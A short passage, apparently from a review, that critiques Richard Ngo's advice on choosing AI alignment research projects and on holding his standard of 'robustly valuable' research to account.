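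Ngo also suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. He compares the alternative to investing in a stock market bubble with a plan to sell before it bursts, which makes the bubble bigger. His advice would have been good in 2022, when alignment researchers at three companies were each helping to build a chatbot that somebody else might otherwise release. It is less helpful for a project like the 2017 one, which could be worthwhile for one small team even if it would be a waste for the whole field to pursue it. Ngo concedes that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations.

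Ngo offers one of his beliefs for others to hold him to. In *What just happened?*, he argues that research is robustly valuable to the extent that it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. But this standard relies heavily on researchers' aims and character, which are hard for outsiders to verify. If such a project did harm, its supporters could decide afterwards that the understanding had not been deep enough or that the researchers had lacked integrity. To prevent that, Ngo would have to say now which projects meet his standard and which results would count against it.
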